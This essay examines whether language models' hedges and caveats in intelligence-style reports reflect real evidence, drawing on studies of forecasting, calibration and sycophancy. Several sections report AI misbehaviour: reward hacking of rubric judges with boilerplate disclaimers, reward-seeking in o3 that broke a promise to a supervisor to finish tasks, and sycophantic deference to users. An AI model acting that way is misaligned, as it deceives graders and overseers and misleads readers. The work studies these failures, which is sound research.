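After imitation usually comes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a grader's scores shape the model's answers. For open-ended writing, the grader is often an LLM judge with a rubric. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and each criterion has a weight:

> reward = Σ (weight × mark) ÷ Σ weight

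If a developer turned ICD 203 into a rubric with criteria for stating a confidence level, describing the sources, noting uncertainty and mentioning alternatives, the boilerplate version of the brigade report could get full marks. If the judge rewards all caveats equally, training pushes the caveat rate towards 100 per cent for both weak and sound sourcing. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, as it does when a model imitates reports without their evidence, but here the number of caveats also more than doubles.

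Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics like this. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards in some runs, and a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, gave them in others. Three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three frontier models.

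On medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge, so most of the new credit was undeserved by the end. With the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 on a separate medical benchmark by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. A developer who watched only the training score would have missed this decline, because the weak judge's scores kept climbing almost to the end of training.

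The judges' mistakes would matter for analytic products. In about a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. In another sixth, the judge found the main claim but missed that a required reason or qualification was absent. ICD 203 requires analysts to express uncertainty and explain it, so a judge with these habits would give full credit for expressing it, which is the easier part. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe an earlier finding by He and colleagues, whose models learned to fool graders by adding wordy assessments of their own answers. A paragraph on confidence could easily fool a grader in the same way.

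A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9 per cent for things it should avoid, such as errors. After medical training with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

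| Medical questions, strong judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer criteria met | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Safety, rated without the rubric (1 to 7) | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Completeness (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |

Disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, increased more than any other category of content, but frontier models rated the answers no safer. That is close to what one would expect from boilerplate. However, the figures don't show whether the model put the disclaimers where patients most needed them. The researchers call their evidence on the rubrics' structure correlational, and they trained only once in each setting. Their final graders were also models, which may share some blind spots with the judges used in training.

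*RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins, points out that a model can also exploit the judge's biases. Judges' dislike of hedging, for example, could become part of the reward even though no criterion mentions it.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to exploit a rubric without any concept of a grader, because training reinforces whatever scored well. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. For example, a model might notice that it could rig a programming test but do the job properly because it expects a grader to catch it, which would be reward-seeking without reward hacking.

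A model that learned the form without the substance could still write excellent caveats. It might tie each caveat to the evidence if it predicted that reviewers would check the sources, and use boilerplate if it predicted that they would only look for the expected headings. Nobody could distinguish it from a model that always ties its caveats to the evidence by reading reports written under strict review.

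Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred, say, single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. Finally, the researchers gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their styles:

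> gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

The users always prefer the opposite style to the grader, so a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Without this conflict, a model that learned that the grader liked single quotation marks might adopt them because it inferred that users liked them too. For the main comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of raw rates, so that rates near 0 or 100 per cent didn't hide a change.

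The researchers checked the method on three versions of another model, each trained to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader increased during training, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The largest effect came in a test of honesty against finishing a task, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to do the job. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With those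 preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the change, including that later snapshots had absorbed the invented documents better, and found none that accounted for it. The result may still be particular to o3. In a LessWrong post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

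*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest when an AI might learn the form without the substance. A skill such as fixing a particular kind of bug helps with only some tasks. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, could help with nearly all of them, so each extra kind of task strengthens the habit. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, more varied training favours it in the mathematical model. A developer who trained one AI on graded legal memos, medical notes and intelligence reports might therefore make it good at guessing rubrics.

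The post's writer warned that several of the assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that every answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. A reader objected in a comment that if guessing the grader's wishes works only when the model also has the ordinary skill, the model might do better to improve that skill instead of guessing.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. In principle, a developer could treat adding caveats regardless of the evidence as a trait and use the framework to investigate which part of the training was making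 it more common.

### Pressure against hedging

One reason models don't hedge at every opportunity may be that people prefer confident answers. In preference training, raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind they choose. The crowd workers in the experiment by Gudibande and colleagues gave high ratings to confident, well-structured answers and could easily miss the errors in them. If raters like these determined the rewards, the model would learn that warnings lower its reward. This evidence is indirect because the researchers used the ratings to test their models, not to train them.

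An agency that adapted a commercial model could therefore be adding a reward for caveats to a model that had learned to avoid them. The two pressures don't simply cancel. Many developers limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. Under a common form of that limit, a fixed reward for including a caveat multiplies the odds of one by the same factor in every case, and a fixed penalty divides them. Suppose a model starts by flagging 95 per cent of weak cases and 20 per cent of sound ones, and take 16 as an arbitrary factor:

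| | Caveat rate, weak sourcing | Caveat rate, sound sourcing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95% | 20% | 4.75 |
| After a reward for caveats | 99.7% | 80% | 1.25 |
| After a penalty for caveats | 54% | 1.5% | 35 |

Rewarding caveats makes them nearly worthless as a sign of weak sourcing. Penalising them makes the remaining ones very informative, but leaves almost half of the weakly sourced judgements without a warning. Preference training could thus make a model overconfident even while its caveats remain informative. If the model could not tell weak sourcing from sound to begin with, neither the reward nor the penalty would create that ability, and the ratio would stay at 1.

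### Would a capable model weigh the evidence anyway?

There is a good argument that much of this applies only to weak models. If the source files are in the prompt, the best way to predict an analyst's caveats is to judge the sources as the analyst did. A capable model can do that, so imitation training should push it towards the substance.

In training, a model receives a penalty for each prediction, measured in bits, that grows as it gives a lower probability to what the analyst wrote. In the earlier example, a model that puts the chance of a caveat at 44 per cent in every case averages a penalty of 0.99 bits per report, while one that recognises weak sourcing averages 0.51. Assessing the evidence roughly halves the penalty, but that saving of half a bit is small compared with what the model can gain from predicting the other thousand words of the report. A small model might never learn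 to assess the evidence, but a larger one is more likely to because it has already learned the easier patterns.

The success of imitation on closely matched factual questions and the better performance of larger starting models both support this argument. But even a more capable model can't recover evidence that the prompt leaves out. Without the source files or any clue to their quality, the best prediction any model can make is 44 per cent, and a more capable one will only get closer to that figure.

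A model that learns to predict analysts' writing accurately also learns their faults. If most of them write "moderate confidence" out of habit, as the NIU researchers suspected, a model that predicts them perfectly will write it too. It may have assessed the evidence well enough to give a more accurate confidence level, but imitation training doesn't reward it for departing from what the analysts wrote.

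Under reinforcement learning, a stronger model is more likely to write the specific caveat correctly, but also more likely to work out that the judge would have accepted a vague one. The results for o3 make the latter plausible, though they concern code and broken promises. None of the experiments described here involved training a model on intelligence products. To test the imitation argument directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on finished reports alone and another on the same reports paired with their source files. They could then give both copies new cases with source files and compare how much more often each flagged the weak sources than the sound ones.

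## Do a model's hedges track what it knows?

A report can misuse the word "probably" in several ways. If the events it calls probable happen only a third of the time, the word is miscalibrated. If it calls almost every event probable, the word may be well calibrated, but it doesn't help the reader tell one case from another, so it lacks resolution. If the writer was almost certain, or had no idea, the word misstates the writer's uncertainty, so the hedge is unfaithful.

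An agency can detect poor calibration and poor resolution by comparing forecasts with outcomes. To detect unfaithful hedging, it needs evidence of the writer's uncertainty besides the wording. People remember their last answer, so this evidence is hard to get from them, but researchers can ask a model the same question twenty times and see how much its answers vary.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

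> Brier = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

To see where a score comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let *w* be a group's share of all forecasts, *q* the share of its events that happened, and *b* the base rate, the share of all events that happened. Within a group, the average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging this over the groups and rearranging gives a formula that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives:

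> Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so it should be as close to zero as possible. Resolution measures how far the groups' outcomes differ from the base rate, and should be high. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the events an agency forecasts happen, and compare four invented forecasters:

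| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% for half the cases and 30% for the rest, both correct | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 70% and 50% for the same two halves | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 90% and 30%, assigned at random | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

A forecaster who says 60 per cent every time, or "likely" in ICD 203's terms, is perfectly calibrated if 60 per cent of the events happen. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, although the forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Reflexive hedges have the same flaw, which is called poor resolution.

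The timid forecaster, who says 70 and 50 per cent, separates the cases as well as the best one. A reader who knew the forecaster's record could correct the forecasts by treating 70 as 90 and 50 as 30. A reader of the constant forecasts can't do this, because every case gets the same number.

The random forecaster does worst, even though its varied vocabulary might look like careful judgement. A model that had learned to vary its probability words without weighing the evidence would likewise be less useful to readers than one that wrote "likely" every time.

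### How well human analysts hedge

Intelligence agencies rarely keep such scores. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) urged the US agencies to measure the accuracy of their forecasts. They found that many people there resisted the idea and preferred to have reviewers critique the analysis.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later coded the outcomes. The forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always gave the base rate, and 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent.

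The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The researchers' correction raised a forecast of 75 per cent to 90, and one of 90 to 100. It reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, though the researchers had fitted it to the same forecasts.

The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Yet they were not significantly better or worse on those questions at separating events that happened from events that didn't, so their extra caution seems to have reflected the importance of the question rather than what they knew. They did separate events less well on harder questions, which justified some extra caution, but they added too much.

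Mandel and Barnes suspected that the underconfidence came from a professional norm of caution among analysts, who must defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials. They considered underconfidence usually less harmful than overconfidence in intelligence work. An article about the study in Policy Options offers a simpler explanation: people who are right most of the time can hardly be overconfident. That would predict less underconfidence on harder questions, but Mandel and Barnes found more.

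A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". It also found very good calibration and resolution, along with underconfidence. So human analysts' hedges can be very informative, at least in this one government's reports. But a model trained to imitate these analysts might also learn to hedge more on important subjects. The extra hedging would look prudent but mislead a reader who took it as a sign of weak evidence.

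The main scores leave out the vaguest forecasts. About 16 per cent of the unconditional forecasts in the first study had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts' unit considered too imprecise to convert. When Mandel and Barnes treated each of these as a 50 per cent forecast, the Brier score worsened to 0.097, which is still good. A developer scoring a model should count such forecasts too, because a model could improve its average score by wording the hard cases vaguely.

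Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) described the same problem at the CIA. In his example, a briefing officer reports that a country has built a new airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that it is "possible" the country will make it a strategic base. The last statement protects the officer, because no outcome can contradict it. But a listener can't tell whether the officer puts the chance at 5 per cent or 50.

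Kent wanted analysts to use a few odds expressions with consistent meanings. A later note on the CIA's copy of the essay says that his efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail, though the ICD 203 table now does much of what he asked. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's report on a CIA survey, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

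That disagreement can do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable.

### Language models as forecasters

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied the same split of the Brier score to language models. They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models received only the question, with no documents and no internet search. On events that resolved after mid-2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while giving the base rate every time would have scored about 0.216. The researchers published the components for Claude Opus, and they look very different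 from the Canadian analysts':

| | Canadian analysts | Claude Opus, question only |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.193 |
| Resolution as a share of uncertainty | 76% | 16% |

Opus was about as well calibrated as the analysts, but it was much worse at telling cases apart. Even perfect calibration would have improved its score only to 0.181.

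The comparison was unfair because the analysts answered different questions, largely chose what to forecast, and could consult intelligence reports and colleagues. For a model given only the question, a forecast near the base rate may be the honest answer. Li and colleagues expected internet access to improve the models' scores, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. So the result doesn't show that Opus would hedge the same way if it had good evidence.

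The four Claude models also tended to make their largest errors on the same questions. The correlation between their squared errors was 0.53 for events before 2025 and 0.75 for later ones. Li and colleagues saw this as consistent with a shared strategy of hedging towards the base rate. That is plausible, but good forecasters would also make large errors on the same questions whenever something unlikely happened.

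The results on geopolitics, the category closest to intelligence work, are too limited to support a conclusion. On the same 34 questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

To tell whether a model is just hedging, a developer should look at the components of its Brier score as well as the total. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that models trained on different rewards can improve their Brier scores by similar amounts for different reasons, such as having more information about the outcome or less bias.

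### Does the wording match the model's own uncertainty?

A model could forecast well and still choose words that misstate how sure it is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a model answers that a certain general was "probably" born in 1961. The researchers ask the same question 20 more times. If five of the new answers contradict 1961, they put the model's confidence at 0.75. An LLM judge then estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, going by the wording alone, which they call its decisiveness. For a response that makes several claims, they average the differences:

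> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of sign. If "probably" suggests a 70 per cent chance, the answer about the general gets a score of 0.95.

A model that is usually confident could score well on this measure by never hedging. To prevent that, Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. They tested the Gemini and GPT models of the time on factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their answers varied a lot, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers told them to express uncertainty, the best score was 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated uncertain ones firmly.

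The researchers treated 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model can easily beat that by hedging every answer equally. If it made every answer sound 50 per cent sure, its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study. The faithfulness score therefore has a weakness like that of calibration, and a higher score may only mean that a model has started to hedge everything. Researchers also need to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

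In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfully 16 models' wording reflected their confidence on ten sets of questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set. When the researchers compared averages across the sets, they found no statistically significant correlation for 14 of the 16 models between how decisive the answers sounded and how confident the model was. Their own prompts, which encourage a model to reflect on its confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61 per cent.

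They also found that matching confidence to accuracy doesn't make the wording faithful. Two methods for improving accuracy-based calibration reduced GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on one set of questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

These scores depend on how people interpret hedges. A model might consistently use "perhaps" for answers to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence, and a reader who learned this pattern could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

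The models' hedges didn't have dependable meanings, even within a single model. Most went with similar levels of confidence, and the confidence behind a given hedge changed from one kind of task to another. The ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly stable across tasks largely because it included unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between the rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It fell less in a few smaller models.

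For many models, then, readers may learn something from whether a hedge is present, but much less from which hedge the model uses. Analysts following ICD 203 have to make finer distinctions, among seven bands of probability. Liu and Cohan didn't test the directive's table, though, and a model might use words with defined percentages more consistently than hedges of its own choosing.

They also tried a reflective prompt of the kind that had improved faithfulness in *MetaFaith*. It made the confidence levels behind different hedges even more alike in all four models they tested. This is consistent with the worry that a better faithfulness score can come partly from more uniform hedging, but doesn't prove it.

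### Long reasoning and long reports

Most of these studies used short answers. The nearest evidence on longer text comes from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), which examined the chains of reasoning that some models write before answering. It compared the wording of each step with three estimates of the model's confidence, one from the model's internal activations, one from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, and one from ten fresh continuations from the same point.

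The researchers found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its hedges more faithful, and that prompts that had helped other models mostly did not help reasoning models. This seems to conflict with earlier studies, cited in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), which found that reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

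The three estimates also disagreed about the same text. On a set of very hard expert questions, an open model called QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.82 by the first method, 0.61 by the second and 0.70 by the third. Part of the gap may come from differences in scale, but a hedge could still count as faithful by one method and unfaithful by another. The model answered only 11 per cent of those questions correctly, so steps that it would repeat consistently could still lead to a wrong answer. Faithful hedging shows readers how confident the model is, but they still have to check whether that confidence is justified.

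Yona, Geva and Matias put current models' typical faithfulness between 0.5 and 0.7. They warned that a model could learn to sound uncertain by following a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, without drawing on its own confidence. Such a rule would often be right, because models know less about obscure subjects. In an intelligence report, a model following a similar rule might add a caveat to every judgement about a closed country, including those with excellent sources. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tried to tie hedges to the model's own confidence by training models on their own sampled answers with hedges added.

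These methods need some care with forecasts, because a model that gave 60 per cent in all 20 runs would be completely consistent about an uncertain event. Repeated runs are therefore better evidence of what ICD 203 calls confidence than of likelihood. If a model's estimates for the missile brigade ranged from 30 to 90 per cent, a statement of "high confidence" would be unfaithful. If they were all close to 60, the statement would match the model's behaviour but might still be unjustified, since the model could be making the same mistake about one bad informant in every run.

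### How often models guess

Newer models have taken a test of a simpler choice, which is whether to answer at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. It measures what a model knows without searching. One of its results is a "hallucination rate":

> hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

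A model can lower the rate by declining to answer when it doesn't know. In April 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17 per cent, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

The firm also gives each model an overall score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not declining. Artificial Analysis later reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, scored 43 and answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the firm's description suggests, the model got about 24 per cent wrong and declined about 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 73 per cent, meaning that it usually answered even when it didn't know.

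A large difference in this rate would matter to a reader. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. If the first model's rate is 70 per cent, it gives 35 wrong answers and declines 15 questions, so 59 per cent of its answers are right. If the second model's rate is 20 per cent, it gives 10 wrong answers and declines 40 questions, so 83 per cent of its answers are right.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, though. In the results that included Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

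The rate doesn't show how well a model hedges either, because it depends only on whether the model answers and whether the answer is right, not on whether a wrong answer came with a warning. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time and have no sign that it is wrong.

A model that withholds its doubtful answers also loses some correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model with near-perfect calibration, a 25 per cent error rate and a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. The researchers argue that a model should instead give such answers with an honest hedge.

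That argument is especially strong for intelligence work. A model that declines to name a general's birthplace may save an official from an error, but if it declines to estimate whether a brigade will deploy, it avoids the kind of difficult judgement that analysts should make under standard 8.

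## Does an alternative views section show independent judgement?

A model can avoid a difficult judgement without declining to answer, by giving an estimate and mentioning another possibility so that its answer can be defended whichever happens. Under Standard 4 of ICD 203, analysts should go beyond mentioning a plausible alternative and discuss its assumptions, how likely it is and what it would mean for the customer.

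In the missile brigade example, a formulaic passage might read:

> Alternative view: The activity could be preparation for an exercise. We judge this less likely.

It gives no probability and no reason for rejecting the exercise. An official could delete the passage and the rest of the report would read the same, although a rater who has to give marks for headings might still reward it. A fuller passage might read:

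> We put the chance of an exercise at about 30 per cent. That would mean the informant is wrong about the order, as in the last two reports. If it is an exercise, the brigade will be back at its base within days, and sending our own forces north could provoke a crisis for no reason.

The number ties the alternative to the main judgement. If deployment has a 65 per cent chance and an exercise has 30, only 5 per cent remains for everything else. A writer who raised the chance of deployment to 85 per cent to please the customer would have to cut the exercise to 15 per cent or less and might have to explain why, whereas the formulaic passage could stay unchanged.

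### Assigned and sincere dissent

An agency can assign a devil's advocate to make sure someone argues for an alternative. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether this works as well as having someone who believes the alternative.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a case. Each saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these members favoured a low award, as the participant did. A third either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants were told that the dissenter really held this view, and others that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

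The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view, while the sincere dissenter prompted them to consider other views. In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real position and whether it matched the assigned one. They also counted and rated the solutions participants came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the assigned view. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

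Other researchers found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone privately favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate procedure to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference.

There is still a good case for assigning the role, because a group may have no sincere dissenter, or may have one who is afraid to speak. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that US intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet. An analyst in that position might find it safer to dissent when assigned to do so.

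Assigned dissent can also improve the work itself. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer than groups that used dialectic inquiry, a debate between opposing plans, but produced better assumptions. Both methods assign the dissent, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a sincere dissenter.

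When a developer instructs a model to write an alternatives section, the model's dissent is assigned, like that of a devil's advocate. In Nemeth's experiments, the same arguments had less effect when they came from a devil's advocate than when they came from a sincere dissenter. This suggests that officials may think less hard about such a section even when its arguments are good. The comparison is an analogy, because the dissenters in the experiments were presented as people.

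### Israel's devil's advocate unit

According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, Israeli military intelligence created a permanent devil's advocate unit in 1974, after failing to foresee Egypt's surprise attack the previous year. Its job is to check and contradict other branches' assessments. The unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

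In the three weeks before the 7 October 2023 attack, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters to all senior military and political decision makers, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Senior officials ignored both of the unit's written assessments, and the unit had only a handful of staff by then, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

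The unit's dissent was substantive because it included a specific warning that proved right. Officials may have discounted the warning because contradicting others was the unit's job. But the Institute for Defense Analyses found that junior analysts and border sentries also raised the alarm repeatedly, and their superiors ignored them too. Nobody had assigned them to disagree, so sincere dissent was not enough to make superiors listen either.

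The public account depends heavily on leaks, and whoever leaked the warnings may have wanted to influence who was blamed. Warnings that came true are also easy to remember. An official deciding how seriously to take the unit in September 2023 would have needed to know how often its earlier warnings had not come true.

### Tests of competing hypotheses

The Cipher Brief's article recommended training all analysts in structured techniques instead of relying on lone contrarians. The best-known technique for weighing alternatives is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

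The most relevant test used fifty intelligence analysts, and two papers report on it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared two groups from the same cohort, one that had recently trained in ACH and used it and one that had done neither. The ACH group's probabilities were marginally less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning that they broke rules such as the requirement that the chances of all the possibilities add up to 100 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that the same ACH group was also less likely to use the base rates.

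In the brigade example, suppose that fuel trucks gather for ten exercises for every deployment, and that the informant's report is three times as likely before a deployment as before an exercise. The odds of deployment are then 3 to 10, or a 23 per cent chance. An ACH table has no natural place for the ten-to-one base rate. In the table, the report counts against an exercise and nothing counts against a deployment, so an analyst who follows it will choose deployment.

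In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel made the task more realistic by giving 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, but ACH still did not make their probabilities more coherent. In a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

Defenders of ACH can reply that the researchers supplied the hypotheses in the probability tasks. These tests therefore couldn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of possibilities they would have missed, which may be its main benefit. The tests do show that a completed ACH table is poor evidence that the analyst judged the probabilities well.

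### Does the headline move with the customer?

A good set of alternatives is also poor evidence of analytic independence, which means reaching the judgement the evidence supports, whatever the customer would prefer. A model could describe the exercise hypothesis well and still raise its estimate of the chance of a deployment because the official seemed to expect one. In research on language models, this tendency to agree with the user against the evidence is called sycophancy.

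Models often defer to a user's stated belief on factual questions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a particular wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average across seven model families, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026).

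Intelligence questions are harder to score, because the right answer is usually unknown and the customer's opinion may be evidence. An official who believes that the brigade will deploy might have spoken to someone the analysts haven't, but an official's wish that it deploy is not evidence that it will. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) isolates the effect of preference by asking a model for everyday advice twice. The second request states a preference against the model's first answer but adds no new argument or information, so only the preference can explain a reversal.

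Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, found a way to deal with beliefs. They first ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate that the model ought to reach after seeing the evidence, by its own figures:

> P(outcome | evidence) = P(evidence | outcome) × P(outcome) ÷ P(evidence)

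Suppose a model initially puts the chance of deployment at 50 per cent. It assigns the informant's report a 60 per cent chance of arriving if the brigade is going to deploy, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. The overall chance of the report is then 45 per cent, so once the report arrives, the estimate should rise to 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.45, or 67 per cent.

The researchers then ask for the estimate in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from an unnamed third party, and with the same prediction from the user. If the model in the example answered 67, 70 and 82 per cent, the 12-point rise from 70 to 82 would come from attributing the prediction to the user instead of the third party. The comparison is imperfect because some users do know more than an unnamed third party.

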